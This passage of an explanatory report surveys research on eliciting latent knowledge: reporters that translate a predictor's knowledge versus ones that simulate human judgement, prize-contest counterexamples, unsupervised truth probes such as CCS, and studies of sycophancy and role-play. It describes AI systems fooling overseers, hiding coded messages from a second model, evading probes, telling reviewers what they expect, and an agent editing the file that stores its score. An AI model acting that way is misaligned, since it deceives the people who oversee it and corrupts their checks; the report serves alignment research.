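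A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. It goes through the points in space, finds the one with the diamond, and sets the human node to match. A *human simulator* takes only the videos and the actions from the predictor, and infers from them what a person would infer. Let z be everything the predictor has worked out, v the videos and a the actions. Then:

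direct translator's answer = the answer according to c(z)

human simulator's answer = the answer according to h(v, a)

Here c is the map from the predictor's net to the human's net, and h is human inference. The person was right in every labelled case, so c(z) and h(v, a) agree and both reporters score perfectly. The rival concepts "the diamond is there" and "a person would conclude that the diamond is there" therefore fit the labels equally well.

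If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside, because careful labelling can make errors rare. If a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, any error rate well below one in 10,000 could be low enough. But even with perfect labels, the human simulator would score as well as the reporter that states the facts.

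The reporters differ once a thief can fool the camera. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, describes in *ELK prize results* a thief who puts up a screen that plays a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. On the tenth, it takes 1/512 of a second and, in this example, goes up entirely between two frames of video for the first time.

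| | Attempts 1 to 9 | Attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The thief takes the diamond | The thief takes the diamond |
| What the video shows | A screen going up | An undisturbed room |
| Direct translator: is the diamond there? | No | No |
| Human simulator: is the diamond there? | No | Yes |

On the tenth attempt, the predictor's nodes still include the screen and the empty pedestal, so the direct translator answers "no". The human simulator answers "yes", because a person watching the video would see an undisturbed room and think the diamond was safe. If the labelled cases all resemble the first nine attempts, training gives no reason to prefer either reporter. And if the owners use a human simulator to approve plans, the search will again favour plans that fool people.

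Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with clear answers. They look for clear failures, such as when a model correctly predicts the visible effects of a theft but its reporter outputs that no theft occurred. They don't define knowledge or require a reporter to decide whether a diamond is still the same one after its atoms have been replaced one by one over many years.

### Better labels

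The researchers test ideas by playing a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where it fails. They reject the method if the breaker finds even one plausible failure.

The builder might start by getting labels from a trusted person who knows more than the onlookers because they operate the vault. The operator tries to fool the onlookers and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator uses number 9. An onlooker who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates onlookers won't match the operator's label. But a reporter could match the operator's labels by imitating a more thorough person who checks all hundred. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands, such as a fact about transistors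 that lets innocent-looking activity corrupt the computer's memory.

AI assistants might teach people enough to label those attacks too, but this could be expensive. The predictor only has to be trained to predict well, and explaining what it has learned to people may take far more work. A model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only predicts the fold. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds little to the cost of training, so that nobody gains much by skipping it. If the budget for teaching people is limited, the reporter could learn to imitate the best-informed people available, and it would fail on anything they don't understand.

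In the most radical version, people search for the changes to their own net that best predict the videos, much as networks are trained, and adopt them. They would then understand as much as the predictor, at least in the sense of predicting equally well. But the best net for predicting video may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could not use it to tell whether the diamond was safe.

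### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If the labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, developers might be able to steer training towards one of them by adding a penalty to the loss, as researchers do when they fit a probe. Neither reporter makes errors on the labelled questions, so training should favour whichever has the smaller penalty.

Penalising complexity could favour the direct translator over the human simulator, though perhaps not when the predictor is large. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from one net to the other. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor until it is the more complex of the two.

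A penalty on computing time is more promising. The direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to make new ones about what a person would think. This advantage could last as predictors grow, but it disappears if the human inferences that come up in training are easy, because the time they take then stays fixed while translation takes longer. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone could write training questions hard enough to keep translation faster.

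Developers could also count the computing time that the predictor needs before the reporter can answer. Suppose the thief's screen rips long after the theft. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the video will reveal it. The approach fails if the thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the thief controls the camera, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that answers as soon as either is established will finish sooner than a direct translator.

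Developers could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors, because a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs videos, while a dictionary for one predictor is useless for most others. But a human simulator could escape the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they didn't match those it had stored. These details take up little space if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation built from a few physical laws would be.

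Developers could also look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose the vault repeatedly accesses one part of the computer's memory. The predictor gives a 49% chance that this leads to tampering that hides a theft, and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. Together, these give about a 50% chance that the video will show a safe diamond. People notice the memory access but don't know what it does, so they put both chances at 1%. The human simulator has to explain the videos using the human probabilities, which make the two explanations equally likely. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in about 25%, but hardly ever both. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without this suspicious pattern.

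But a reporter could run the same check on itself and adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues suspect this could take less computation than translating from a very large predictor, but say their argument for this is far from conclusive.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new methods and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples the organisation had already listed. Most entries explored approaches its researchers had already considered, and the researchers described counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

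Some entrants suggested rewarding answers that are hard to predict from the video. The same video can come from a safe diamond or a well-hidden theft. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator's answers differ, so varied answers might be a sign of translation. But a reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one of the scenarios that fit the video. Its answers then change with the predictor's state without describing what that state represents.

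The most common prize-winning idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, because random answers would be little help. However, a reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, for instance by choosing between two wordings with the same meaning. If the developers removed differences in wording, the reporter could hide the code in claims that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

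The thief's screen suggests another test. The ninth and tenth attempts differ by about two thousandths of a second, yet the human simulator's answer switches from "no" to "yes". One winner proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But a small change in the state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" hardly alters the state but reverses the fact.

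Another winning proposal resembles the interventions researchers use to test whether a network relies on a concept. The developers edit the predictor's state until the reporter changes one answer, let the predictor recompute everything that follows, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A human simulator could pass this test by monitoring one small part of the state for signs of editing. On finding an edit, it could answer as a person would if told to suppose the altered fact.

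*elk contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes making the predictor pass its understanding through human concepts before it makes a prediction, so that describing the world wrongly should make its predictions worse. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to this type of proposal is a predictor that describes an imaginary room with a computer in the corner running a calculation the predictor needs. The part of the system that reasons in human terms does the calculation when it works out what happens in the room. The predictor gets the result it needs, even though the description has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

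Other entrants would start with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer, then strengthen it gradually and update the reporter at each step. This is close to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates. The approach could fail if the predictor develops a second, very different way of modelling the world. The reporter would then have to learn an entirely new translation, and imitating people might be easier.

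#### Asking for a better judge than any in training

Entrants also proposed training the model on judgements from increasingly careful people, labelling each judgement with how careful the person was, and then asking the model for the judgement of a perfectly careful person. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might simply learn how the labelled judgements came about, and behave badly when given a label that no real judge could have.

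Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a related idea on language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting one earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how suggestible the evaluator was. A label in the prompt described this suggestibility. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator with no suggestibility. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, against 47.9% for models trained without labels. In three of the nine training runs, however, the training failed and the model kept its original tendency to agree.

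When s was below 1, training rewarded the truth more than agreement, so the successful models only had to continue a pattern they had seen. In another experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on politically slanted responses labelled with their slant, then asked for unbiased ones. An AI grader rated it even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. But the original model had scored 82.0%, so the new label may have partly restored behaviour that the slanted training had suppressed. Both experiments show that a model can sometimes follow a description of a better evaluator, but because somebody could judge the answers, they do not test whether it would report a fact that no evaluator could see.

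### When the concepts do not match

Several of the counterexamples depend on translation being complicated. Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In their version, the predictor models every cell, while people see only the total number of live cells in each large block of the grid. People explain the changing totals with a few kinds of object, such as one that stays still, one that flickers and one that moves diagonally.

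Each object is a pattern of cells. The direct translator has to contain an object's pattern to report where the object is, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, and the complexity of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is therefore simpler than the direct translator, even though the predictor only applies a few short rules to every cell.

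The payments agent's concepts could also be finer or broader than the engineers'. A model with broader concepts might predict how a society behaves from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy concepts that are neither finer nor broader than human ones and that people have no words for.

Christiano and colleagues trace the problem to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. The agent's goals are a function U that gives a value to each state in the old model, so it needs a map φ from new states to old ones. The value of a new state x is then U(φ(x)). In the paper, φ is meant to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. Christiano and colleagues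 object that such a map could still match a vault with a hacked camera to the peaceful vault in the video, because to a human observer the two behave identically.

### What real networks might do instead

All these counterexamples describe networks that could exist, and problems that are unmanageable in the worst case are often easy in typical cases. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks do not reason with a single Bayes net, but they doubt that a method that worked on messy networks would fail on a simple one. They also fear that a method that works on today's models could stop working, with little warning, soon after models surpass people. They find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce a truthful reporter, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

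If they had to deal with a powerful model immediately, they would train many different reporters and be suspicious of a plan if any reporter reported tampering. A human simulator would rarely report tampering that a person could not see, so even one warning would be worth taking seriously. According to *Returning to ARC*, the Alignment Research Center aims to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect misalignment. In 2026, Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

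Translation may also be easier than the Game of Life example suggests, because people and networks learn about the same world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions using different hidden variables. They prove that under certain conditions one agent's variables must be functions of the other's, and the result still applies when the conditions hold only approximately. *core assumptions of elk* argues that the whole problem assumes some overlap between the predictor's concepts and ours. If the predictor did not use anything like the concept of a diamond, there might be no natural difference between translating its knowledge and simulating a person.

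But even if a translation exists, it may be long, and training may not find it. Wentworth and Lorell's result also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, but the most dangerous plans are those whose effects the predictor can foresee and people cannot. Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Claude Sonnet had features that responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures, but the network that predicted orbits so well had not learned anything like Newton's law.

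#### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

A reporter might be wrong even if it never models a person. Suppose the predictor has one node for "the diamond is on the pedestal" and another for "the camera shows a diamond", and the two agree in every labelled case. A reporter that translates "the diamond is there" as the second node will match all the teacher's answers. But it will be reporting whether the camera shows a diamond, which the predictor does represent but which isn't what the teacher meant.

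Many dictionaries can fit the same labels. Ten yes-or-no nodes have 1,024 possible states, and a dictionary for one question assigns "yes" or "no" to each. If people label 1,000 of the states, the other 24 can take either answer, so 2²⁴ dictionaries (nearly 17 million) match every label. These dictionaries split evenly between "yes" and "no" on any unlabelled state. Logic has a general version of this problem. A sentence is true only under an interpretation that specifies what its words refer to, and Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true.

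Sutter and colleagues' proof about flexible maps raises the same difficulty. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), if nothing limits the translation, then under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm. Requiring the translation to lose no information isn't enough, because even the most flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested were reversible.

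Some limit therefore has to come from the structure of the network. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability. A researcher who finds a neuron that seems to represent the diamond might rule out the interpretation "people think there is a diamond" by looking at how the neuron relates to others. But for a concept spread across much of the network, the researcher would need a general rule for choosing between interpretations. If anyone could state such a rule fully, developers could use it as the penalty that the reporter's training lacks.

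The argument shows that correct answers on cases people can label, however many, are not enough to establish that a reporter tracks the facts. It does not show that trained networks become human simulators, or which kind of reporter is easier for a real model to learn. Experimenters can investigate this when they know more than the labeller. For the payments agent, a junior engineer who misses a certain kind of fault could label old code for training, and a senior engineer could then test the reporter on code with that fault. If the reporter flagged the fault, that would be evidence against the simplest human simulator. But a reporter that simulated a better engineer would also flag it, so the test would not show how the reporter handles faults that no engineer can find.

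## Finding what a model holds true without trustworthy labels

A senior engineer can test a reporter on faults that a junior engineer misses, but nobody can label faults that no engineer can find. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to read what a model holds true with fewer human labels, or none. Most of these methods search the model's activations for a *truth direction*, which separates true statements from false ones.

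### Truth, belief and assertion

Suppose the payments agent reports that its new code is safe. The agent's internal representation of whether the code will lose payments may be correct, wrong or absent, and its report may not match that representation. If the agent represents the code as safe when it isn't, its report is an honest mistake, and even a perfect reading of its activations would repeat the mistake. If it represents the loss but still reports that the code is safe, the same reading would show that the report contradicts its internal representation.

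Belief is the hardest of these to define. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect sabotage and deception, counts a response as a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement the model believes is false. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, so it accepts any of several kinds of evidence. One is that the model did well on training text where doing well required treating the statement as true.

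*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses behaviour instead to identify what a model believes. It defines a model's *default belief* as the position the model takes consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers check consistency by sampling five answers, and they drop every question the assistant gets wrong. They can then test whether a probe recovers the default belief when the model contradicts it while playing a role. Because the default belief matches the truth on every remaining question, the test cannot distinguish a probe for belief from a probe for truth. Consistency is also weak evidence of belief on questions that nobody can check, because a human simulator, which gives the answer a human would believe, would also give the same answer five times.

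### Easy labels or no labels

One strategy, *easy-to-hard generalisation*, is to train a probe or a model on cases that people can label, in the hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. The labels indicate which concept people want, but other concepts may fit them equally well. Another strategy, *unsupervised elicitation*, is to use the hard cases without labels and search for a concept that behaves as truth should, for example by never applying to both a statement and its negation. The hard cases are the right ones to learn from, but nothing in them indicates which concept people want.

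Developers also struggle to tell whether easy-to-hard generalisation has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that developers need a better way to judge the hard task in order to validate an easy training task, and that they chose the easy task because they lacked one.

### A loss that needs no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known unsupervised method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS).

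1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and save the activations. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to turn the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true.
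4. Adjust the probe to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second term, a probe could score perfectly by always giving 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
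| 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row shows that a probe that gets every answer backwards does as well as a correct one. Burns and colleagues used labels to pick the more accurate reading of the probe and reported that one, though they also described how one might choose without labels.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions into the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in that case the probe recovered information that the model's answers no longer reflected.

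#### What Alice thinks

A prompt might contain a favourable film review followed by "Alice thinks it is negative". A probe for the review's sentiment might give p⁺ = 0.9 for "It is positive" and p⁻ = 0.1 for "It is negative". A probe for Alice's opinion would give 0.1 and 0.9. Both probes have a loss of 0.01.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe outputs that property and reaches the lowest possible CCS loss. In their experiments, CCS and two other unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent. When they added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to film reviews, the methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly in a 70-billion-parameter model. Ending each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random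 reduced accuracy on sentiment to chance.

More demanding consistency tests might exclude features that track random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such tests would exclude features that track a character's beliefs. Models need to represent what different people believe to predict what those people write, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts.

Results were more encouraging when labels were available for easy cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the name "Bob". The best method, a linear probe trained on labelled prompts without Bob, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones with Bob. CCS recovered 54% in the harder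 test, and only 15% when trained without labels on all the questions together.

#### Answers that predict one another

Later methods look for consistency across a whole set of answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents *Internal Coherence Maximization*. In its large-scale version, the model labels every example and the procedure repairs any contradictions. The procedure then splits the examples into groups and relabels each group using a copy of the model trained on the labels of all the other groups, before starting another round. The labels that remain are those the model can predict from the others.

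*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why this can raise accuracy. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of all the answers, with the pretrained model as the starting point. Preferring coherent answers therefore discourages explanations that would need many unlikely exceptions, somewhat as a penalty on large weights does in a probe. Such methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. But a political party's answers to a hundred questions may also predict one another well, so coherence alone does not show which answers are true.

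### Three harder tests

Methods may also do well on standard datasets because those datasets are easy. Truth is usually their most prominent feature, true and false statements are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages and found that no method did reliably well on them.

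Each method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one (judging statements about which of two numbers is larger), and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with no further training. The researchers tested CCS, a probe trained on the easy task, a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), and several ways of prompting the model. One of the prompting methods, *bootstrapped prompting*, gives the model its own earlier labels as worked examples. It had previously produced labels about as accurate as those of Internal Coherence Maximization, and much more efficiently.

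#### When something else stands out more

For the first challenge, the 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's opinion is more prominent to the model than the punctuation or tense.

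They found a similar problem in LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In their data, whether a statement leans left is unrelated to whether it is correct. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than correctness, as they should. When the prompt was about factual correctness, the labels still matched leaning better, except with methods that combined many PCA probes. In a third dataset, of comments on news sites, most methods meant to identify sexually explicit comments identified toxic ones at least as well.

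The probe trained on easy labels also failed on LIAR, so training it on clear statements about numbers was not enough to identify true statements about politics.

#### When nearly every example is safe

The second challenge is that almost all the examples may be harmless, as with changes to a payments system. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands by an AI agent. Some sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. The researchers varied the share of safe sequences in the unlabelled training data and measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one.

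When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers, which did not use those sequences, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. This is a strong result for easy-to-hard generalisation, but the same method scored only 0.67 on the smaller model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none of the commands in the malicious ones, so some methods may have benefited from detecting that model's commands.

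With only incorrect maths solutions to learn from, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with balanced data. This is surprising because every solution labelled "true" in that set is wrong, so subtracting the average activation for each label should also remove the information about truth. With only correct solutions, both methods did much worse, as expected.

#### When there is no right answer

The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the value judgements. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

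relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores, with both kinds weighted equally

Suppose the maths scores are +1 and −1 equally often, so their variance is 1. If every value judgement scores 0, the overall variance is 0.5 and relative confidence is 100%. If the value judgements also score +1 and −1 equally often, relative confidence is 50%.

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60% on the larger model, including some that separated correct from incorrect maths with an AUROC above 0.8. Bootstrapped prompting was simply overconfident. It scored well on maths but gave extreme verdicts on politics. CCS instead mostly separated maths from politics. A gap between the two groups' averages also lowers the score, so a low score doesn't always mean that a method treats opinions as facts.

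#### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped to mix the two strategies, using unlabelled hard cases to find candidate concepts and easy labels to exclude the wrong ones. They trained some probes on the CCS loss and easy labels together. They also combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes. One version added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed, on most examples, with the combination so far. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task.

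These combinations sometimes resisted a distracting feature, most clearly when the PCA ensembles kept correctness separate from political leaning. None did so reliably on all the tests. An older method, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to make a distracting feature stand out less. It did not noticeably help when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

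### Failures that nobody would notice

Developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels. In that setting, a probe for the wrong concept can look just like a probe for truth, with low loss and consistent verdicts on a statement and its negation. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method had learned the wrong concept, developers might not find out until it failed catastrophically. High scores on ordinary maths problems would not rule out this error, because those problems lack the features that mislead the method.

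Their results may even be somewhat optimistic, because they used correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's direction meant "true". The payments engineers would have no such labels for the question they care about.

The engineers could still catch some failures by adapting the film-review experiment. They could add a note to randomly chosen files saying that a respected colleague has approved the code. If the probe's outputs change with the note, the probe isn't measuring whether the code is safe. The engineers can check this without knowing which files are safe. But the check covers only the cues that somebody thinks to insert. It also assumes that the model isn't trying to interfere with the method, a possibility that Canavan and colleagues did not test.

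### Telling the model how good its labels are

Developers may know why some of their labels can't be trusted. Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which Harris and colleagues tested on arithmetic and political slant, uses that knowledge by describing each evaluator in the training prompts and then describing a better evaluator in the deployment prompts.

The controls suggest that the model used the meaning of the descriptions. In the arithmetic experiment, correct descriptions cut the model's rate of agreement with wrong answers to 21.6%. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so they no longer matched the rewards, the rate was 47.6%, about the same as with no descriptions. With correct descriptions, the rate rose steadily as the prompt described more suggestible evaluators. Overall accuracy was 73.8% with correct descriptions and 51.5% without descriptions. In the political slant experiment,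 a grader judged models trained with shuffled descriptions even-handed 49.4% of the time, about as often as models trained without descriptions. The grader came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, so it may have favoured their style.

But the arithmetic baseline was easy to beat. The reward for accepting a wrong answer varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If it was spread evenly over that range, it averaged 1, the same as the reward for rejecting a wrong answer, so training without descriptions would not favour either response. The model trained this way agreed with wrong answers about as often as the untrained model did (47.4%). A harder test would train only with evaluators who reward agreement more than truth, so that the better evaluator in the final prompt would be of a different kind from all of them.

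Someone also has to know how the labels go wrong. The payments company could record that a reviewer never checks simultaneous transactions, but it can't describe a weakness that all its reviewers share and none has noticed.

### One truth direction or several

A probe trained on easy cases can work on hard ones only if truth has much the same direction in both. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

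Probes trained on ordinary facts hardly transferred to sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user had claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, including sycophancy, so there is a general direction that training on ordinary facts alone does not find.

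Training a model to be an assistant seems to make the problem worse. In the same model, probes for ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training and 0.62 after it. This matters for the payments agent because telling reviewers what they expect to hear is one of the failures its engineers most need to detect.

Ying and colleagues also found that steering the model along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. Researchers may therefore be able to read the general direction even though the model doesn't use it.

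#### More steps to the answer

The truth direction can change with difficulty, even within one subject. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used statements ranging from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many cities in a list are in Germany. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on them, so the information was present, but not along the direction found with the shorter lists. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two, and worse again with three.

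This looks less promising than the 75% that Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered on hard questions. The difference may be partly because Mallen and colleagues' hard questions were the hardest quarter of the same dataset, while Poulis and colleagues added steps to the reasoning. Working out whether 40,000 lines of code will lose payments also takes a great many steps. But the largest model that Poulis and colleagues tested had about 9 billion parameters, and a more capable model might represent the results of longer reasoning more clearly.

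The results also depended on the layer and the prompt. In early layers, a probe that was nearly perfect on statements like "Paris is in France" labelled almost all true statements containing "not" as false, and false ones as true. This error disappeared in the middle layers. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question.

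A more complex probe is unlikely to solve these problems. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for good results on the same dataset, but the results were worse on other datasets and worse still on other types of task. Probes with more capacity generally transferred worse than linear ones.

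### Directions that flip during a conversation

The direction can also stop matching the facts while a single conversation is under way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, first fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using basic questions with no earlier conversation. They measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones:

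margin = sum over questions of (probe's score for the right answer − probe's score for the wrong answer)

A negative margin means that wrong answers look more factual than right ones. The margin became negative after the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The direction might have represented something like "the right thing to say here", which normally coincides with the truth, so the researchers fitted a new direction that also had to work on opposite day.

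That direction also flipped for questions about the conversation's topic. The researchers replayed two published conversations, one about machine consciousness and one about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the AI ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the margin for those questions was negative, while basic science questions kept roughly their original margin. A fresh conversation with the model had a similar effect. When the script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories presented openly as fiction changed the readings much less.

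Lampinen and colleagues think role-playing explains this better than a change in the model's beliefs does. The model's answers changed along with the probe's readings, and its accuracy on the chakra questions, for instance, fell from 77.8% to zero. The probe tracked what the model would assert in these conversations, so it could not have served as a check on those assertions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

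CCS, an unsupervised search method, did no better. It usually scored below chance on questions about a long conversation's topic and was sometimes unreliable even on basic facts. Steering along the same direction could push answers one way early in a conversation and the opposite way later. The study covers only a few conversations, chosen to be dramatic. Its activations were recorded after the answer was already in the text, so it doesn't show that the direction affects what the model says. The changes were larger in bigger Gemma models, which suggests that scale may not make truth directions more stable.

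Ordinary exchanges can also mislead a probe. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to a small Qwen model's first answers to trivia questions, then applied the same probe after the user asked the model to answer again. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's correctness reading rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, so Tran concludes that the reading tracks the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true. Results from another model partly supported this, but the pattern did not hold in four others.

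Repeated requests also failed to correct the Qwen model's errors. Of 81 wrong answers that remained after one repeated request, further requests corrected two, while stating the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. The payments engineers can't supply the correct answer, and the agent will have worked through hundreds of steps before they question it. They would do better to fit and test their probe on equally long old jobs whose faults are now known than on short factual questions.

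## What the model pursues: the task, the reward or the grader's approval

A perfect truth probe would show the payments engineers whether the agent represents its new code as safe, but not what the agent does with that information. An agent that represents a fault might repair it, report it or hide it from the tests, depending on what it is trying to achieve.

A model can represent a goal without pursuing it. To write its reviewers a useful note, an honest agent has to represent what the tests cover and what the reviewers will look at. It may also act on that representation, for example by writing extra tests for cases the existing ones miss. A model *pursues* an outcome to the extent that it changes its actions when different actions would bring the outcome about. An agent that learns that the tests favour a worse way of storing payments is pursuing a good test result if it switches to that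 method, but is pursuing something else if it warns the engineers instead.

### Where good work, reward and approval come apart

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of tests, a person or another model, and its score, the *reward*, determines which behaviour training makes more likely. An agent could learn to pursue good work (what the people who set the task wanted), high reward (a large number in the training record) or the grader's approval (a favourable verdict). These goals lead to the same actions as long as the grader judges accurately and the record matches its verdicts. The table shows where they lead to different actions.

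| Situation | Agent pursuing good work | Agent pursuing reward | Agent pursuing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests catch every fault | Writes sound code | Writes sound code | Writes sound code |
| The tests miss a rare failure | Handles the failure | May ignore it | May ignore it |
| The agent can edit the file that stores its score | Leaves the file alone | Edits the file | Leaves the file alone |
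| Nobody will grade the work | Writes sound code | Unclear | Unclear |

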